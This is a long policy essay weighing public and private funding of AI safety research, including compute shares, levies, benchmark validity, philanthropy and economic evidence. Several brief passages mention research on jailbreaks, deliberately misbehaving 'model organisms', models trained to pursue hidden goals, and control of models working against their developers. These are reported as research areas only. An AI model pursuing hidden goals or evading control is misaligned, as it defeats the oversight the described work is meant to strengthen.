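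In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it allocates computing power. Safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If research and development took three-quarters of the company's computing power, safety's share of the total would be about 4.5%. The 6% is less than a fifth of the share of research budgets that Bengio and Hinton had asked for, but the two measures differ because a research budget also pays for staff.

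OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring may well make the models safer, but it is a running cost rather than research. If a law required companies to spend 20% on "safety" without defining the term, a company might meet much of the requirement through monitoring, without doing any research.

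*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers a way around this problem. The law would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this computing power to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so regulators would not have to judge each project. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and later rise to perhaps 25%. However, companies may keep their newest code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to their products.

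Starting low has a drawback, though, because safety knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. In the scenario from Gan's model where the chance of catastrophe fell to 51%, safety research got more than a third of the computing power at first and less later. A constant share of 14.8%, with the same loss of service to customers, leaves the chance at about 58%. The model assumes that regulators can identify safety research, which the AI Futures Project doubts.

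A required share also doesn't determine whether the computing power would come from customers or from capability research. Gan finds that slowing capability research becomes the cheaper choice for customers when that research uses more than about 64% of a developer's computing power. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use as well as research, so it does not prove that Anthropic was over the threshold.

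### Levies and who has proposed them

Under a levy, companies pay for research that other people do. Each company pays an amount based on some figure in its accounts, and someone else decides how to spend it. The AI Futures Project's plan partly works this way, because companies could meet their minimum by donating computing power to outside non-profits.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a pooled fund in July 2025. The leading developers would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the outside experts who assess the developers' models, so no assessor would depend on a company for its fee. Koivula and Tlaie cite the collapse of Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

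Six companies paying those amounts would raise between $60 million and $300 million, at least twice the cost of the $30 million testing method imagined earlier. The money is meant for assessments, but a similar fund could also pay for research into better methods. The plan would be voluntary at first and run through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so companies could stay out and still benefit from the results. A compulsory levy would prevent that. It would have to be based on something other than profit, because OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable and, as Ramzanali notes, pay no federal corporate income tax.

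Most of the AI taxes that American politicians and companies proposed in 2026 are unrelated to safety research. In June, Anthropic suggested that AI companies, itself included, should help pay for the cost of lost jobs (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*). In July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested taxing AI companies to fund a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). A House bill would tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Osmonbekov (2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*) describes it as a response to possible mass unemployment. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would spend its tax revenue on things such as apprenticeships, support for displaced workers, and energy and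 water systems (Reason Foundation, *Democrats pivot on AI*).

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would tax companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales and pay every American more than $1,000 a year, with any surplus going to healthcare, education and housing (The Next Web, 2026). Those payments would total about $340 billion a year. Even a $300 million research fund would be less than a thousandth of that, so a lack of money does not seem to be why these plans leave out safety research. Ramzanali's 34 options, published in October, are likewise meant to raise revenue, discourage layoffs, make data centres cover their local costs and check corporate power. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips and, unusually, ties the revenue to safety research.

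New York's RAISE Act is a partial precedent for making AI companies pay. It lets the state's financial regulator charge fees as part of its new role overseeing large AI developers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The regulator will write rules, enforce them and report on AI safety each year, but the firm does not list funding research among those duties.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) prefers a tax credit for companies that do safety research themselves. Taxpayers would share the cost, and the government would again have to define safety research. ARI takes what it calls an expansive approach, with eight qualifying areas that include data privacy and AI governance. The credit would also be worth little at first to a company with no taxable profits, unless the government paid it in cash.

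A levy still requires someone to recognise good research, but that is easier than enforcing a duty to test. A regulator has to pass or fail each company, and a mistake may let a dangerous model through or keep a safe one off the market. A research fund can back several approaches and drop the ones that fail. It would still need the companies' cooperation, because outside researchers can't study a model without access to it. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want assessors to have secure access to the models and a protected way to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

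## The case for a smaller government role

Supporters of levies and testing duties want companies to pay, but they still rely on the state to set rules or choose research. Other critics doubt that the state should direct this research at all. Some of them object to most public funding of science, while others accept it in general but object to funding a particular topic, or to the government endorsing a method before anybody knows whether it works.

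### Would private funders step in?

The biochemist Terence Kealey argues that companies and charities would pay for most useful science if governments did less. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he says a grant helps the project that gets it but takes scientists away from work "the market was trying to fund". A public red-teaming programme might hire people who would otherwise have done similar work at a company or charity, so taxpayers would get less new research than they paid for.

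Kealey cites an OECD study of 21 economies in which private research spending was associated with economic growth and public research spending was not. Growth is a poor measure of safety research, though, because it doesn't capture any attacks the research prevents.

He also rejects Nelson and Arrow's free-rider argument. He argues that copying a discovery often costs so much that companies need not worry about rivals using it for free. This is more plausible for a developer's private collection of attacks than for a shared benchmark.

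Kealey thinks private bodies can handle standards too. In Cato Unbound's *Replies on Public Goods and Crowding Out* (2013), he quotes an 1876 report by William Sellers, who believed that Americans could agree on things like screw threads without their government. But a manufacturer gains from using the same screw thread as everyone else because its parts will fit, whereas a standard safety test may only make its product look worse. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) draw this distinction in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and conclude that companies usually need outside pressure to adopt standards that protect other people.

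Two other contributors to the 2013 debate gave the best replies to Kealey. David Guston agreed with him that science is not a public good, but argued that governments need their own research because they have to regulate and settle disputes between people who know a lot of science. Victoria Harden pointed out that people cannot always trust the clinical trials that drug companies publish. Kealey admitted he could not say categorically that either was wrong. He also accepted that profit-making companies should not do all the research, and that a government would have to step in if charities failed to.

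Kealey's view therefore depends on whether charitable foundations would take over the work of a public programme that closed. The DNA screening benchmark is weak evidence against him, since no standard benchmark was broadly available until NIST built its test set, although a foundation might have paid for one a few years later.

### What counts as safety research

Another worry is that public money for "safety" will pay for work that mainly makes AI more powerful. The House Science Committee complained to NIST that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity. If funders can't define safety, researchers can describe almost any AI work as safety research.

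In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety tests track general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to combine them into one capability score per model. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked whether each safety test ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. For comparison, the ordinary tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 0.40 as low.

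| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday ethical norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Being confident only when likely to be right | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past safeguards) written by people | −0.31 |
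| Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked capability. A developer could score higher on one of these by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues suggested that researchers have a similar incentive to relabel capability work as safety work when they apply for grants, though the study's data covered test scores, not grants.

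A high correlation between a property and model capability suggests that the property will improve anyway as models do, though it doesn't prove that research on the property makes models more capable. A grant to improve such a property may achieve very little, which is a good reason for a public funder to fund other work.

Later work has partly confirmed the finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that some safety tests, including tests of ethics and bias, tracked capability more closely than other tests of the same property. Tests meant to measure the same safety property often ranked models quite differently. The results held for models released before and after October 2024.

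Other results depend heavily on what the test measures and how it is scored. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' inclination towards unsafe behaviour and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with a general knowledge test, but the correlation fell to 0.16 when the paper counted only how often models recognised harmless records. The headline score was also flawed because a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models.

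Ren and colleagues wanted anyone who creates a safety test to report how closely it tracks capability, but they did not propose cutting safety research. Funders could ask their grantees to report the same thing. The research organisation Data & Society drew a different lesson from the House committee's complaint, arguing in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) that if safety methods lack validity, NIST should help build sound ones.

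The objection is weak when applied to red-teaming. In the 2024 data, more capable models tended to be slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, so there was no reason to expect larger models to solve that problem by themselves. Ren and colleagues did not look at DNA screening or deepfake detection. One kind of screening research does carry a risk of overlap, because software that predicts what an unfamiliar protein does could also help someone design a harmful one.

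A funder could test the objection by applying a new safety technique to an existing model and measuring the model's safety and capability before and after. If the model became safer but no more capable, the funding would have achieved its purpose. If both scores rose in project after project, the sceptics would have a strong case.

### Standards that come too early

A method can be hard to replace once a government endorses it. Companies build their procedures around it, auditors learn to check it, and a law that refers to a voluntary standard can make it compulsory. If a regulator had adopted the R-Judge benchmark's headline score, a program that labelled everything unsafe could have passed while more discerning models failed.

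NIST also warned in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) that a standard that gets ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". It thought recording where digital content came from might be ready for standardisation, but red-teaming, watermarking and the detection of synthetic content needed more study. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large American companies, supported filling gaps in the science before writing standards.

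Formal standards are also slow to produce. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and report that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes 18 to 36 months to develop one. Some interviewees expected certificates to lose their value soon after being issued, because developers keep changing their models. Others described the influence of big technology companies. One contrasted people paid to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. An early standard might therefore lock in a method that suits the largest companies.

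The European Union wrote its AI law before the standards it depends on were ready. The AI Act outlines safety requirements and leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that AI standards were immature compared with those in similar industries, which could make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent.

These are good reasons to delay a standard but poor reasons to delay research. NIST recommended studying the immature methods faster. Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal standards bodies handle well-established matters, such as management procedures, while AI safety institutes and industry groups write detailed testing specifications that they can revise more quickly.

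Keeping the government out would not stop a poor method from taking hold either. Desai and colleagues found that developers releasing commercial models often report only one bias benchmark, the accuracy score on a set of questions called BBQ. No regulator made companies choose this score, and models' rankings on it are closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

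The fear of lock-in would be exaggerated if agencies regularly withdrew tests that no longer predicted real failures. ISO's timetable makes regular withdrawal unlikely for formal standards. The danger is smaller for an institute that publishes its own guidance, because it can change that guidance without waiting for dozens of countries to agree.

### Content detection and free speech

Content detection faces a political objection that the other two methods largely avoid. On 6 February 2024, Republican investigators in the House of Representatives published a report accusing the National Science Foundation (NSF) of paying for AI censorship tools. They put the total at nearly $40 million, including $13 million for three universities and a software company, according to The Washington Times (2024). The University of Michigan, for example, received $750,000 to develop WiseDex, a tool to help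 technology companies deal with misinformation.

Hours later the House weaponization panel subpoenaed the National Science Foundation's (NSF) internal records, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). Senator Ted Cruz also questioned the NSF about what he called censorship projects. His questions, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship*, covered a $5 million award for a therapy toolkit for journalists targeted by harassment campaigns. In 2025 the NSF canceled grants for misinformation research.

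The US Constitution largely prevents the government from ordering a website to remove lawful opinions. The serious version of this objection is that the government could instead pay for a tool that makes removing them easy, and leave the website to use it. This could happen even if nobody at the NSF wanted censorship and the researchers who helped build the tool only wanted to study rumours.

Three senior Democrats on the House Science Committee replied in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024) that the investigators were intimidating scientists who studied media literacy. Their statement defends the researchers but leaves open how companies might use the researchers' tools.

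A better reply for content detection is that judging whether AI made something is different from judging whether it is true. Neither a bank checking a caller's voice for signs of cloning nor a website looking for fake sexual images of real people needs to assess anyone's opinions. WiseDex was meant to address misinformation, so complaints about it don't automatically apply to a deepfake detector.

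Where fakes are rare, most warnings from even the best detector in *LAION-Mobile* would be false alarms. A website that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove many real photographs, perhaps including evidence of wrongdoing that someone powerful would like to dismiss as fake. Even a perfect detector could be used to remove legitimate satire made with AI. These dangers justify limits on how websites use detectors. They also make research on error rates more valuable, because without it nobody can tell how much genuine speech a detector would block.

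An audit of how websites use a publicly funded detector would help to settle the free-speech objection to it. The objection would be weak if websites used the detector almost entirely against fraud and sexual abuse, and rarely removed lawful posts. It would be much stronger if they removed lawful political posts, especially if they treated one side more harshly.

### Support for research on AI security

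Politicians who object to research on misinformation do not necessarily object to public research on AI. In May 2025, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, which deals with competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to give the US AI Safety Institute, a testing centre within NIST, a larger role. Their letter, described in the committee's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025), called for better understanding and prediction of China's progress in AI. That is narrower than general safety research, but it would still give a public AI laboratory more work. Cruz also asked the NSF whether it supported security restrictions on basic research because of collaboration with China, which is a question about protecting public research.

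Congress could respond to the free-speech objection by cutting money for content detection and keeping it for red-teaming and DNA screening. Kealey's objection, that state research spending does not stimulate innovation, applies to all three. In *No to ARPA*, he applied it to Britain's plan for a research agency modelled on the American defence agency ARPA. According to The College Fix, however, he has said that he does not oppose all government funding of science but wants more science funding to be private.

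## Would companies and philanthropies fund the research anyway?

Public money increases total research only when it pays for work that nobody else would have funded. Economists call this additionality. If a government spends $30 million on a testing method that Google or a foundation was about to fund, it has mostly saved them $30 million. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular grant, but private funders' existing choices give some indication, as do fields in which luck decided who received public money.

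### What the leading developers publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, provided the paper appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted it best.

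| Area | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements of their answers, or on an AI substitute for those judgements | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what goes on inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable under attack or in unfamiliar situations | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
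| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's attempts to gain resources or control | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get a model to report what it has actually learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Look for safer ways to build AI, for example with mathematical proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Deliberately create misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 |
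| Multi-agent safety | Study what goes wrong when AI systems interact | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a model could do if it worked against its developer | 0 |

The top two areas account for 50 of the 80 papers. To explain this pattern, Delaney and colleagues asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback began as a safety technique, but it is especially useful in products because it makes chatbots much more helpful. Even within this area, the researchers expected companies to prefer techniques that bring quick benefits over speculative ones, such as having two AI systems argue while a person judges the debate.

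Red-teaming falls mostly under robustness and safety evaluations, which together account for 19 papers, nearly a quarter of the total. Companies clearly do some of this work without government grants, and they may do more than they publish, because publishing ways to resist attacks can help attackers. Delaney and colleagues still thought governments and philanthropists might usefully fund evaluations, however much companies spend, because testers who depend on companies may make their tests too easy.

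A count of papers is a rough guide to effort, since one paper might take a month and another three years. Some of the gaps are also partly a result of how the search was done. DeepMind had a team working on interactions between AI agents and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well agents cooperate, but the search missed such papers because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. The mapping has no bearing on DNA screening or content detection, because neither is a way of building a safer model.

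### How the forecast has held up

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would still have little incentive to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and create evidence against itself if its products later cause harm. The obstacle to work on multi-agent safety is that nobody may know which company to blame for harm, as the Federation of American Scientists described. Safety by design takes years and might mean abandoning the methods behind today's best-selling models.

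The prediction about multi-agent safety held for less than two years. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced on 11 June 2026 that up to $10 million was available for outside research on the subject. The funders were Google DeepMind, Google.org (Google's charitable arm), Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, the British research agency whose creation Kealey opposed. They wanted researchers to build simulated marketplaces for testing agents, study how groups of agents fail, attack the systems that agents use to establish their identity, and find ways to monitor deployed agents.

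Google's interest makes commercial sense. It expects that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with one another, and people will be reluctant to use agents that fail when they interact. Delaney and colleagues predicted that the subject would become more relevant as companies developed agents, but doubted that this would overcome the problem of blame.

The fund's rules suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. Under the criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers consider whether a "clear market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem, which is in effect a test of additionality. Companies cannot lead projects, but they can join teams led by a university or non-profit. The fund is also small. Its $10 million would pay for ten awards at the $1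 million maximum. The announcement gives only a combined total for all the funders, so it isn't clear how much of the money is Google's and how much is public money from ARIA.

Companies have kept working on model organisms too. Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach, and Delaney and colleagues thought the company might continue even if this went against its commercial interests. For its March 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged teams to find it. In August 2026 another developer, Thinking Machines Lab, offered grants of up to $50,000 for outside safety research (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The suggested topics include the conditions under which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave more broadly. The grants are credits for the company's own model-training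 tool, so they probably cost it less than their face value and may bring in customers.

The forecast looks most plausible for safety by design, where outside funders play a large role. When Delaney and colleagues made the forecast, ARIA had already put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to build AI with mathematical guarantees about its behaviour. The companies may be doing similar work privately, but any commercial return would take a long time.

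A government that chose projects using the 2024 forecast would have been right about some gaps but late to notice that others were closing. Companies' incentives change when their products change, so a list of neglected topics needs regular checking.

### Harm after release

Companies publish relatively little about what happens when people use their products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at six American universities or at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts for terms related to risky uses, such as medicine and finance, and to problems such as misinformation and false answers. These subjects accounted for 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'.

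Those are shares of all the papers on generative AI, most of which are not about safety, so low percentages are not surprising. The differences between subjects are more informative. Strauss and colleagues, who divided the credit for joint work, counted about 2.3 times as many papers from the universities as from the companies overall. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation, a category that included spam and phishing, and the companies published 8. On medical uses, the counts were 53 and 9. But on invented facts and coding errors, the companies published nearly as many papers as the universities, 24 compared with 28. This fits the Federation of American Scientists' expectation that companies will fix the failures that drive customers away.

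The study provides little evidence about provenance marking. Its copyright category, which included papers that mention C2PA, a standard for recording where content came from, had only two papers from companies and three from universities. But Strauss and colleagues focused on text models, so they would have missed much of the research on images and video.

The universities' 6% is awkward for supporters of public funding. University researchers often depend on public grants, yet they gave these subjects barely more attention than the companies did. One reason may be that they can't get the data. A developer can see what people ask its chatbot, what the chatbot answers and which safeguards fail, while outsiders have to rely on press reports and a few released collections of chats. Developers have good reasons to keep these records private, because the records could reveal bias or manipulation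 and lead to lawsuits.

A grant to study the harm AI systems cause after release would probably pay for work that companies would not publish, but it might not achieve much without access to their records. Arranging that access could matter more than the size of the grant. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of the records and giving accredited auditors fuller access, with legal protection for the companies that share them.

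Secrecy also makes it harder to tell what a company would have done anyway. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons. A public programme could unknowingly repeat a company's unpublished work. That would waste some money, but other companies, regulators and DNA suppliers would learn what the company had not published.

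### How much philanthropy pays for

Dorshow's claim that foundations are too small for the job looks doubtful for at least some kinds of research. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety research, AI security and training people for the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, more than the Federation's proposal would redirect from existing federal AI research budgets in a year, although some of the grants cover several years.

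Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution does mathematical and experimental research on alignment and uses AI to speed up the theory. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. Resolution plans to pay well above what universities and non-profits usually offer, though it won't match the shares that frontier developers give their staff. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

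A government with $160 million to spend on AI safety would now have less reason to choose alignment theory, at least until Resolution shows what it can do with the money. Philanthropists can act quickly and take risks that a civil servant might struggle to justify. Coefficient Giving first discussed an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved $10 million for it 12 days later. Speed can also mean less scrutiny, as a typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

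These funders concentrate on dangers from the most advanced AI. Coefficient Giving wants to move quickly because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years. Its other recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy models under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Schmidt Sciences calls basic research on trustworthy AI a global public good. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* features nearly 50 funded projects, many of which develop tests or study how models reason. At least five are about interacting agents and one is about model organisms, so philanthropy was also funding work in two of the neglected areas.

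Red-teaming benefits from these priorities. DNA screening could benefit from Coefficient Giving's separate biosecurity programme, which grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Content detection gets much less attention. It does not appear in Coefficient Giving's account of its plans, and none of the Schmidt Sciences project titles refers to detecting AI-generated images, audio or video. Firms that sell detectors will improve their own products but have little reason to pay for a shared test. Of the three methods, content detection is probably the one where a public grant is least likely to duplicate a philanthropist's.

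Relying on philanthropy also means relying on a few people's judgement. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has several backers, but they include both Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If the largest funders changed their minds about which problems matter, many research groups would be short of money at once. More donors may arrive soon. Resolution expects large sums from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. Coefficient Giving warns that nobody knows how much money will come or when. Donors whose wealth comes from an AI company also may not be the most credible people to pay for testing it.

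A large public programme on alignment theory might also crowd out some philanthropic grants. Coefficient Giving, for example, looks for problems that are important and neglected, and a problem becomes less neglected once a government funds it. This would do little harm if philanthropists moved the money to another useful area of safety research.

### Evidence from medicine, energy and defence

Economists have found ways to measure how public research money affects companies in older industries. One of the best uses the way the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. The NIH scores applications for medical research and funds them in order of score until each institute's budget runs out. The last project funded may be no better than the first one rejected. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) used this fact in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* to identify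 areas of research that received extra funding by chance.

Azoulay and colleagues divided NIH grants by disease, scientific field and year, and looked at applications ranked within 25 places of each institute's funding cutoff. If luck alone decided these cases, about half of each area's applications would succeed. When more than half did, the area received extra funding that had little to do with its scientific promise. They then counted the patents that companies obtained in related areas, including patents that did not cite any NIH-funded work.

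An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more company patents, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to five. A second method, which compared changes in funding between areas over time, gave a more precise estimate of 3.2. If the grants had only replaced work that companies would otherwise have done, the total number of patents would not have risen. About half the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address, which supports Nelson's point that basic research is often useful in unexpected places.

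These results measure what companies produced rather than what they spent. Azoulay and colleagues point out that patents could rise even if private investment fell, for example because scientists trained on NIH grants went to work for drug companies. The comparison with AI safety is also loose. Drug companies patent their discoveries, whereas a good red-teaming procedure may never produce a patent. The NIH also had plenty of qualified applicants just below the cutoff. AI safety has some qualified applicants who go unfunded, since Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals, but Coefficient Giving also says the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out.

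Small American energy firms are a closer parallel to start-ups that sell DNA screening software or deepfake detectors. The Department of Energy awards them research grants through competitions, each with about 11 applicants and one or two winners. Officials rank the applicants without knowing how many will win. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. A first grant of up to $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital, from 10% to 19% in Howell's 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. Economists call it crowding in when public money attracts private money in this way.

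Howell concluded that the grants worked because they paid for prototypes, and probably not because winning impressed investors. The grants helped most when a firm was short of cash. The effect on patents was positive, but its size is uncertain. The National Academies describe Howell's 2017 result as an increase of at least 30%, with often-cited patents given more weight. A later report for the department, Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), puts the increase at about 250%.

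Bigger grants achieved less per dollar. Winners of a first-stage grant could apply for a second of up to $1 million, which doubled their patents but had no clear effect on their staff numbers or revenue. This evidence is weaker because there were too few applicants to compare winners only with those who narrowly missed out. The effect of a first-stage grant on patents also shrank by 20% with each award a firm had already won, and seven companies had each applied more than 50 times.

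For immature methods, this suggests making many small grants to new firms and requiring a working prototype before offering more money. A team with a promising way to recognise redesigned toxins could use $150,000 to build a version that a DNA company can try. The result applies poorly to OpenAI or Google, which can easily afford a prototype. It also depends on having a product to sell, so venture capitalists are unlikely to invest in a free benchmark after a government funds it, however useful it is.

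Howell's study covers the firms that won grants, but a grant might also affect their competitors. *The intellectual spoils of war?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) covers whole industries in several developed countries, as well as individual French firms. Governments might give more money to industries that were about to grow anyway, so the economists used changes in defence research spending, which depend largely on military and political events. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% rise in research that companies funded. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries.

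How much money this represents depends on how much of the research companies were already funding. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on research in an industry where companies spend $1 billion. An extra $10 million of public money would bring in another $50 million to $60 million from companies. If companies spend only $50 million, the same increase would bring in $2.5 million to $3 million.

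Defence companies can also expect the government to buy what they invent, while most safety researchers have no such customer. A government that bought large numbers of deepfake detectors might give companies a similar reason to fund research on them. In AI more broadly, a safety funder may not want extra private research, because public money that persuades developers to spend more on research could mostly lead to more capable models unless the government restricts it to safety.

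AI safety may have a small example of crowding in. UK AISI set up the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the fund's first 60 grants and a total of £27 million, including money from new partners. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, according to *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. A company that might have hesitated to fund its critics directly could give the money to a government-created fund. But OpenAI might have spent the same sum on safety research in some other way, so its contribution does not prove that the British government increased total spending on that research.

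### When there are too few experts

More spending does not necessarily mean more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found from American survey data that researchers' pay rose significantly when federal research spending rose, especially in defence-related fields such as aeronautical engineering. Most research money goes on salaries, and it takes years to train a scientist, so part of the increase paid the same people more for the same work. Goolsbee calculated that estimates which ignore this may exaggerate the effect of research policy by 30% to 50%. Companies without government contracts also had to pay their scientists more, which left them less money for other research.

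This problem could be severe in a small field. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified to do a certain kind of safety research and earn $200,000 each. If a government adds $50 million and nobody new can join the field for two years, average pay could rise to $250,000 without any increase in research. Moretti and colleagues measured spending, so part of the rise they found may reflect higher pay. Average wages rose about 11% at the energy firms that won the first grants in Howell's study, though these firms may have hired more skilled people as well as paying existing staff more.

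Philanthropists are already competing for the researchers a public programme would need. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries, and Resolution's pay policy will make it harder for universities and government institutes to recruit. If a public programme tried to outbid them, it might mainly move people from one safety laboratory to another. It would add more if higher pay attracted people who would otherwise be making AI more capable, though that depends on how readily scientists change subjects. It could also pay for training, or for computing power, which lets existing researchers do more. Resolution plans to spend part of its money on AI that helps with theoretical work, so a shortage of people may restrict some research less than it restricted aeronautical engineering.

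If experts are scarce, it also matters more whether a grant directs them to problems that companies neglect. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, a 2015 study of cancer drugs by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, found that companies concentrated on advanced cancers, where a trial could show sooner whether a drug prolonged life. Trials for early cancers take longer because the patients live longer. Companies usually apply for a patent before they test a drug on patients, so a long trial leaves them less time to sell it without competition.

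Developers of AI safety methods depend less on patents, so the same calculation doesn't apply directly. But a company may be just as reluctant to start a five-year project if its models will change several times before the results arrive. That makes slow research a better use of public money than another round of tests on the latest chatbot, as long as the results still apply to later models.

The cancer study also suggests a cheaper way to get companies to pay. For blood cancers, regulators accept measurements of a patient's blood as early evidence that a drug works, so companies don't have to wait for survival data. Companies invested more in treatments for patients with long life expectancies when such a measurement was available. Red-teaming and content detection have no equivalent, because a good score in the laboratory poorly predicts what happens in use. If public researchers could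 find a test that reliably predicted real failures, companies might fund much of the slower work themselves.

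## What public research did for DNA synthesis screening

Companies, charities and the US government have each paid for part of DNA synthesis screening. Its history therefore gives some idea of what public money added, and what research could not have achieved without a rule requiring companies to use it.

### How a supplier screens an order

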